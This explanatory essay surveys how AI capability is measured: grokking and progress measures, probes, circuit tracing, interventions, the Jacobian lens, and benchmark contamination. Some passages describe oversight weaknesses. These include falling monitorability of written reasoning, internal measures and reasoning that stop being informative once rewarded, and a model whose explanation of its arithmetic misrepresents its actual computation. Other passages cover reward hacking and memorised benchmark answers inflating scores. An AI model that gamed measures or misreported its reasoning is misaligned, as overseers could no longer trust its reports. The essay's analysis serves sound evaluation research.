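If a problem takes ten steps and a model has an independent probability p of getting each one right, it solves the whole problem with probability p^10. On a test of 100 such problems, models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 would both most likely score zero, though their losses would clearly differ. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the expected score from 35 to 90, even though p increases slightly less than it does from 0.5 to 0.6. An evaluator who sees only pass-or-fail scores would report a long period without progress and then a breakthrough.

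The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, so pass-or-fail scoring is a reasonable measure of how useful a model is now, but a poor measure of how close it is to becoming useful.

### The debate over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of the choice of metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, explains Schaeffer's argument using exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. That score can jump while the probability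 the model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly, as in the table above.

According to Barez and colleagues, this explains some of the reported cases but not all. Later researchers found sharp changes in continuous metrics too, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations. Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting weights, the scores may fall into two separate groups. The average over many runs can then rise gradually with model size even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

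*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. With fewer layers, the network cannot compute a solution, so a more lenient metric would not reveal one. The example shows that real thresholds exist, but not that they caused the jumps Wei and colleagues reported, which occurred on ordinary benchmarks rather than on a task chosen for its threshold.

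Averages can also hide sudden change. In an account of learning that Barez and colleagues describe, a model learns many small skills, each abruptly but at different times because some are useful more often than others, so its total loss falls smoothly. An index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can rise smoothly for the same reason. To find the jumps, researchers have grouped training examples whose losses fall at the same time. They identified ideas that a model learned abruptly without any unusual change in its overall loss.

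Model size may be the wrong thing to compare. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that a model's loss in predicting its training text predicts its abilities better than its number of weights does. Performance on a hard task can stay at chance for much of training and then rise once that loss has fallen far enough. The question then becomes what changes inside a single model as it trains, rather than why large models differ from small ones.

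### A network that learned to add on a circle

The clearest example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early on, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly does well on them.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what one network was doing during the delay. The network's task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, and tested it on the other 70%. They used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

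The network soon answered every training question correctly. Its accuracy on the other questions stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

From the weights and activations of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues recovered the method it used:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
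2. It adds the two angles by means of school trigonometry, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). An angle that passes a full circle starts again from zero, which takes care of subtracting 113.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and gives the answer with the highest total.

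With a single frequency, two wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The high-scoring wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so adding the scores from five frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

The researchers tested this explanation by deleting frequencies from the network's scores for possible answers. Deleting any one of the five made its predictions much worse. Keeping only the five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

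### Three phases of training

Knowing the finished method allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for its beginnings in earlier checkpoints. They used two quantities:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when it keeps only the five frequencies. It falls as the general method improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when the researchers remove those five frequencies and keep the rest. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general method instead of memorised answers.

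Both are progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change steadily while an ability forms. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Barak and colleagues of networks that had to work out which few positions in a string determined the answer. The two losses divided the training of the addition network into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
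|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During memorisation the network stores the training answers without using the five frequencies. The trigonometric method then grows for 8,000 epochs alongside the stored answers. Weight decay pushes the network towards this method because it solves the task with smaller weights. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the network suddenly does well on new questions.

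At epoch 9,000, the network's answers showed almost no sign of the general method, although most of the mechanism was there. The network could not yet answer new questions as it stood, but with the memorised part removed, it was already improving. Whether it already had the ability therefore depends on which conditions count as suitable.

Such a delay occurs only under particular conditions. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. When the researchers supplied enough training data, the losses on training questions and new questions fell together, so there was no period of hidden progress. Language models differ from these small networks in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and how often they are trained on each example. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings apply to language models.

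### Measures that need no knowledge of the method

Restricted loss works only for this task and this method. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that larger models would need measures that do not depend on the task, and researchers have since proposed several.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a readout, the last layer, which turns that representation into an answer. Their main measure of the encoder is its critical dimension. They group the representations by correct answer, project them at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, and find the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low number means the encoder separates the groups well.

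They applied this to modular addition and two other mathematical tasks. In every case, part of the fall in critical dimension came before the network began to improve on new examples. That share was roughly 20% to 80% on the training data and 5% to 50% on the test data, so in some networks nearly all of the fall on the test data came after scores had started to rise. Before the scores rose, the last layer was adjusting mainly to the training examples, which helps explain why better representations did not yet lead to better answers.

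Chou and colleagues also found a reported case of grokking that did not involve hidden progress. An earlier study had produced delayed generalisation on images of handwritten digits by multiplying the network's starting weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues found that training under these conditions first made the network's representations worse. The late improvement was largely a recovery from that damage, and accuracy ended at about 80% on a task where a much older method reaches nearly 98%. With ordinary settings, the delay vanished. Judged by its accuracy curve alone, this network looked much like one that had been learning a general method before its accuracy improved.

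Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, tried to detect grokking while it is still under way. The measure compares how far apart the groups of representations are with how spread out each group is:

ILDR = average squared distance between the centres of the groups / average squared distance of examples from the centre of their own group.

The ratio is calculated on examples that the network has not trained on. Golwala raised a flag when it reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs of modular multiplication, each with different starting weights, the flag came before the network reached 95% accuracy on new examples, by an average of 950 steps. The networks reached that accuracy after 4,200 to 5,900 steps. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the flag came at step 5,400 and the network reached 95% accuracy at step 20,200.

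This is closer to a real warning because the rule can be applied without knowing the finished mechanism. But some of the lead comes from measuring it against 95% accuracy. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala found that accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7% in one run, between 31% and 37% in three, and 99% in another. Ordinary test scores may already have been rising in most of these runs when the flag went up. Accuracy also varied too much between runs for the flag to predict how long full generalisation will take. The lead disappeared when Golwala trained on half of the possible questions instead of 30%, and at 40% the flag came 500 steps late.

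Golwala also reduced weight decay when the flag appeared, which delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to about step 16,300 on average. He takes this to suggest that the ratio tracks a condition for generalisation. But weight decay affects grokking anyway, so the experiment would need to compare this result with the effect of the same reduction at other times.

### The local learning coefficient

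The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how freely a trained network's weights can change without raising its loss much. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Measuring it does not require correct answers sorted into groups.

Around a trained network's weights, the settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the network's fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. For example, if a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. The model in which only one weight matters has the smaller λ. Two networks with the same loss can therefore differ in λ, and the one with the lower value is, in this sense,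 the simpler solution.

Researchers estimate λ for a real network by sampling many small random changes to its weights. Barez and colleagues report that in transformers the estimates change direction at the same points in training as known developments, such as when attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, take on special roles. This is useful because researchers don't have to decide beforehand which ability to look for, but it also means that a change in λ does not show which ability is forming. Researchers have matched the changes to known events after training, and no one has yet used λ to predict a transition.

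### Evidence from language models

Researchers have also followed a few mechanisms through the training of language models. The best known is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, it attends to the C that followed the first A B and predicts C again. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The team measured how much a model gains from extra context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. The loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower before the change and about 0.4 lower after it. This means the extra context typically made the actual next token at most 1.16 times as likely before the change and about 1.5 times as likely after it. The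 change appeared as only a small bump on the overall loss curve.

Induction heads formed in the same period. To find out whether they caused the improvement, the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough to form them, instead of the usual two. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement, but it gives little support to the idea that they could provide early warning of it, because the heads and the ability appeared together.

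Two other cases fit that idea better. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, a model developed attention patterns that follow sentence grammar before it improved on a grammar benchmark, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another, the attention circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, and rapid improvement followed. Kendiukhov reports a related pattern in models that continue training on new facts. They first form a rough, unstable circuit for the new knowledge, then improve it while keeping its basic structure.

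An AI system can improve suddenly without any one part changing suddenly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads. The change in any single head was unremarkable, but together these changes produced a sudden improvement.

### Whether the measures can predict

Most of this evidence is retrospective. Nanda and colleagues calculated their network's restricted loss using five frequencies taken from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated it that way at epoch 5,000. They say that their measures cannot predict when the change will come. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede new behaviour share this weakness.

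Tracing a successful mechanism back to its origins also misses false alarms, where similar structures formed in other runs but never developed into a working mechanism. In one small example, Golwala cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, at the moment of the flag, and two of three networks still had not generalised by step 20,000. An early-warning measure needs a record of how often such signals are false alarms, including in networks that were not selected for being likely to grok.

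Goertzel concedes that developers can measure progress within an approach they trust, which fits this research well. Restricted loss is a good measure of progress towards adding on a circle because Nanda and colleagues had established that the finished network adds that way. Nobody has a comparable account of general intelligence, so a developer who says that a poorly performing system is two-thirds complete has no finished mechanism to compare it with and must rely entirely on a theory about which parts are necessary.

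Forecasts made before the outcome is known are still rare. Barez and colleagues describe one by Snell and colleagues (2024), who gave small models extra training on a task. The ability to do the task then appeared in weaker models than usual, and the size of this shift depended on the amount of extra training data. Extrapolating back to no extra training let them predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. The method detects ability that ordinary scores miss, but it relies on retesting models after extra training and doesn't inspect the network.

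## What inspecting a trained model can show about its abilities

Forecasting an ability is difficult, but once a network has finished training, anyone who has its weights can look for the information it holds and the steps that lead to its answers. The main methods support claims of different strength:

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a small classifier to read a property from the activations | The activations contain the information |
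| Circuit tracing | Map how parts of the network seem to affect one another on the way to an answer | A hypothesis about how the model computes that answer |
| Intervention | Change activations or remove a part, then let the model continue | The altered part matters to the answer |

All of them require access to the network, which outsiders rarely have for closed models.

### Probes and control tasks

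To test whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers can run sentences through it, record the activations at each word, and train a probe to predict the word's part of speech from those activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, that may suggest the model has learned some grammar, but it does not prove it.

But the probe learns too. It could use the activations merely to identify the word, memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, and supply the grammar itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. They then calculated

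selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of the activations) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

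The three probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the 1,000-unit network does nearly as well on nonsense, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Selectivity can also rank ELMo's layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

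Control tasks can also give a misleading picture of a probe's selectivity. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random labels, which made it appear the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since activations that make each word easy to identify also make any label attached to words easier to learn.

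A control also needs to allow for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on those. In the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

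### A board inside an Othello model

The best-known use of probes concerns the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The training data did not include the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

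Memorising games could not explain this. The researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the network's error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Since the list of moves determines the board, a powerful probe might have worked out the position itself from the moves. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random weights, so the low error rate depended on what the trained network had learned.

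Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probe had failed. They trained it to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The network predicts moves for both sides, so it makes sense for it to record the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. The information had been there in a simple form, but the earlier linear probe had used the wrong labels, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

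*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. The result is therefore not limited to one small network, but a probe still cannot show that any of these models uses this layout to choose moves.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Circuit tracing starts from an answer and works backwards through the network. The obstacle is that most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be unreadable. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, gets round this as follows:

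1. Researchers train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original but is built from units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects other features and the answer.
3. They discard weak connections, group similar features by hand and draw the rest as a graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One roughly estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the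 estimate can be off by almost 5 and the answer will still be right.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found the same two paths inside the model as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

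The difference would be hard to detect from test answers. If the rough estimate were off by more than 5, the model would answer 85 or 105, with the right last digit and the wrong tens. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 would also answer 85.

The tracing is stronger evidence of ability than the correct answer, because the last-digit feature is also active outside this sum. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to supply the year, 1995, and the journal's numbering implied a starting point of 1959. The model seems to reuse one piece of arithmetic wherever it is needed. GPT-3 showed no sign of such reuse, as it could add up pencils and pens but not chickens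 and ducks.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, and the method copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the original model.

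### Changing the mechanism to see whether it matters

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal Othello board by editing that board. They paused the network partway through its calculation, changed the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, and then let the network finish. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so a network that uses the board should change its predictions to match.

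The network's predictions changed to match the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, they contained an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on that board, against 2.68 for predictions made without the edit. The researchers also changed the represented board to 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network cannot have seen such positions in training, so this is good evidence that it applies something like the rules to whatever board it represents. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations to change a piece from "the opponent's" to "mine".

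Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found, however, that from about the middle of the game the network often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares tend to be legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses more than one method at once.

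These results also seem to conflict with those of Vafa and colleagues, who found that their Othello models tended to group positions by legal next moves instead of by the whole board. But they trained their models further on new tasks, while the editing experiments tested only the original task. A network can use the board to predict legal moves without using it for other tasks. An intervention on one task therefore supports claims about that task, but claims about general ability also need evidence from other tasks.

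Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs in the same way. In the journal citation, they replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. In another example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin, and that it also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would have had no Texas step to replace.

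Researchers can also remove a part altogether. Damage almost anywhere in a model might lower its score, so the experiment needs a comparison. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that AI agents designed and ran on Pythia-1B, a small open model. The task was to keep facts apart from beliefs. If James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should report that belief when asked about James, but answer New Jersey when asked where the final is. Switching off one attention head cut accuracy on beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on facts fell only from 78% to 71% and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% but raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. This contrast rules out general damage as the explanation. The rise to 100% also suggests that the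 intact model's 86% understated what its weights could do, because a competing mechanism was interfering.

### Written reasoning as an intermediate case

Written reasoning counts as a result, but a model that reasons before answering also reads its own text as it continues, so the text can hold intermediate steps of the computation. A long calculation that the network cannot finish in one pass may depend on these written steps. The explanation about carrying the 1 did not help produce the answer, because the model wrote it afterward.

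Sometimes a model's explanation agrees with the tracing and names a concept that did affect its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, another diagnosis in the graph.

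A reader who has only the model's written reasoning cannot tell whether it resembles the addition case or the medical one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that it often misrepresents the internal process. Written reasoning is best treated as a source of hypotheses, like a traced graph. One way to test it is to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

This evidence may also become scarcer. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability (how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning) had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Lower monitorability makes a high score harder to explain, though it does not make the model less able.

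### Reading the demands of a test from inside

The studies described so far each examine one skill. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for internal signals that would distinguish whole benchmarks that mostly require a model to retrieve facts from those that mostly require reasoning. They scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks and examined the internals of up to three of the models.

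One signal was attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the input:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of attention that each token receives. If all the attention goes to one token, H is 0, and if it is spread evenly over 100 tokens, H is about 4.6. Another signal was sparsity, the share of activations that are close to zero.

Sparsity in the lower layers varied a good deal between benchmarks, but this largely reflected how each question ended. When the researchers added the same ending, "Answer:", to every question, the differences shrank, and the new ranking of benchmarks by sparsity correlated only weakly with the old one (0.37, where 1 would mean an identical order). Sparsity did not differ significantly between retrieval and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the added ending.

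Other signals were more reliable. Attention entropy fluctuated more while a model was writing a wrong answer than while it was writing a right one, on all three benchmarks where the researchers checked. They also trained a linear probe to predict the correct option before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy was up to 69 percentage points above the baseline on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 11 points above it on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. This may be because the model already has many facts available when it finishes reading the question, but still has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers caution that part of the gap may arise because wrong options in mathematics often look very similar to the right one.

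Wang and colleagues state that their framework does not directly measure a model's knowledge or reasoning ability. They ran no interventions, so the signals are only associated with the type of task. Their knowledge and reasoning scores for the 16 models are averages of ordinary benchmark results. Their clearest evidence of a shortcut also came from benchmark results. When they replaced the correct option in SciQ with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, but adding the same phrase as an extra wrong option made little difference. The models evidently relied on seeing the right answer in the list.

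### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It translates activations partway through a network into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For activations h, the lens gives

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

J records how a small change in the activations at that layer would change those at the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts because in a single text an activation may lead to a word for reasons specific to that text. W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The other two operations rescale the numbers and turn the scores into probabilities.

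When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. While it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. With other inputs, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

The lens picks out a part of the activations that the researchers call the J-space. They tested its importance by suppressing it. Anthropic's summary reports that Claude still conversed normally, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost what the company calls higher-order cognitive functions. A model can answer easy questions fluently while barely using the J-space, so a good score on them may be a poor sign of whether it can handle a problem with several unspoken steps.

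The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic's researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. It does not give the model a score or measure how well the model reasons. A theory of human consciousness inspired the research, but the researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

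Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to examine the work. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). Before that, they had several exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers, and the Anthropic report changed during this time, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the tool but not on what Anthropic found inside Claude.

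### Whether inspection could replace testing

The argument for replacing tests with inspection is that tests leave some inputs untried. There are about 10^20 ways to pair two ten-digit numbers. One hard case is a carry that starts in the last column and passes through all the others, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. The digits in the last column must add up to at least 10, which has a probability of 0.45, and those in each of the other nine must add up to exactly 9, which has a probability of 0.1. The chance of such a sum is 0.45 × 10^−9, or about one in two billion. A model could therefore get a million random sums right and still fail whenever a carry passes through every column.

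Someone who understood a model's mechanism could check it for rare inputs on which it fails. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, did this for a small transformer that adds numbers. They verified both the method it had learned and how the network carries it out, including in rare cases, and knew of no remaining way to make it fail. No finite set of test questions could support such a strong claim. Inspection would also immediately reveal that a system was a lookup table, even if it conversed well, and might reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests.

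But researchers can check the network against an exact definition of addition, and no comparable definition exists for a good legal brief or a promising research idea. The network was also tiny. Explanations of large models cover only selected prompts and part of the computation behind each. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. Finding a working mechanism is a good reason to think a model has an ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the tools missed it, as the first linear probe missed the Othello board.

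Inspection also lacks an agreed measure for ranking different models, which benchmark scores provide, even if crude. The number of features depends on how researchers build the replacement model, and restricted loss, which tracked progress in the grokking network, has no meaning for a model that uses a different method. Even a complete description of two mechanisms might not settle which model was more capable. For example, it is hard to tell whether Haiku's way of adding is better or worse than carrying the 1 without checking how often each gives the right answer.

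Researchers can only answer that question with results, and the inspection methods already depend on them. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect of an intervention on the model's output as their most important source of validation, and Li and colleagues judged their edits by the moves that followed. Inspection is still useful because once researchers have confirmed a mechanism on some inputs, they can use it to predict what the model will do on others. But to be confident in those predictions, they have to check at least some of them.

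An internal measure may stop being informative if developers train a model to score well on it. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. Removing the representations behind those words undid most of the improvement, so in this case the words reflected something that affected behaviour. If a developer rewarded the words directly, they would be weaker evidence of good behaviour, because training would favour any change that made them appear, whether or not behaviour improved. The same applies to written reasoning if developers reward a model for making it look sound.

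## Scores that overstate ability

Contamination, selective reporting and reward hacking can each raise a benchmark score without improving the system's ability, and each needs its own remedy. For example, keeping a test private does not stop a developer from submitting ten versions of a model and announcing only the best result.

### Contamination

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, and many benchmarks are public too, so test questions can get into the training data by accident. Developers can search the data for the wording of test questions and delete the matches. But paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a benchmark can get past such filters, according to research cited in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026).

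An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much a leak can be worth. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on different data and tested them on six benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
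| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

About 3,700 leaked examples produced more than half the gain that came from 80 times as much clean data. The score on one mathematics contest rose from 21.7% to 40%, but the score on another stayed at 77.5%.

In that experiment, the model received the leaked questions in concentrated form, late in its training. An accidental leak is more likely to put a few copies into an enormous body of text. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studies this case using MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems that a model answers in its own words. The researchers varied the number of copies of the test in the training text. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more.

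Even a single copy affected the loss on the test questions. Researchers usually assume that a model's loss follows a curve such as

loss = E + a/C^b,

where C is the amount of computing used in training and a and b are constants that they fit to the data. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the loss approaches E, the irreducible error. With one copy of the test in the training text, models could get below the E that the researchers had estimated for clean text. If the curve is right, one leaked copy did more for the loss than any amount of additional computing on clean text could have done. This finding is about loss, however, and a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. The sharp rise in scores came with far more copies.

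Evaluators can look for contamination by changing the questions. A model that relies on memory should do worse when someone rewords a question or alters its details, as the GPT models did when Mitchell and Lewis reordered the alphabet in their analogy puzzles. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training ended. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a related study of two coding benchmarks, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most similar to the training text and on those least similar to it.

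Memory may not explain the whole gap, because programmers write most about common problems, which may also be easier. New questions can also be harder than old ones. An older model, trained before either set of questions appeared, is a useful control. If it scores equally well on both sets, but a newer model scores much lower on the new set than on the old one, contamination is the most likely explanation.

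### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a real problem and has to change the code to fix it, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers filter out faulty tasks from an earlier one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

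The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

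Faults like these cause correct answers to fail, so on their own they make scores too low. They affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. A programmer who always wrote correct code but never guessed an unstated requirement would score about 84%, close to what the best models had already reached.

When hidden tests check for details missing from the task description, however, a model that has seen the original solution can pass by remembering it, and the benchmark becomes a test of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

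OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task to test whether they would produce details that were not in the prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact problem description for some tasks. This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the material. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, because OpenAI did not estimate how many points any model gained from that exposure.

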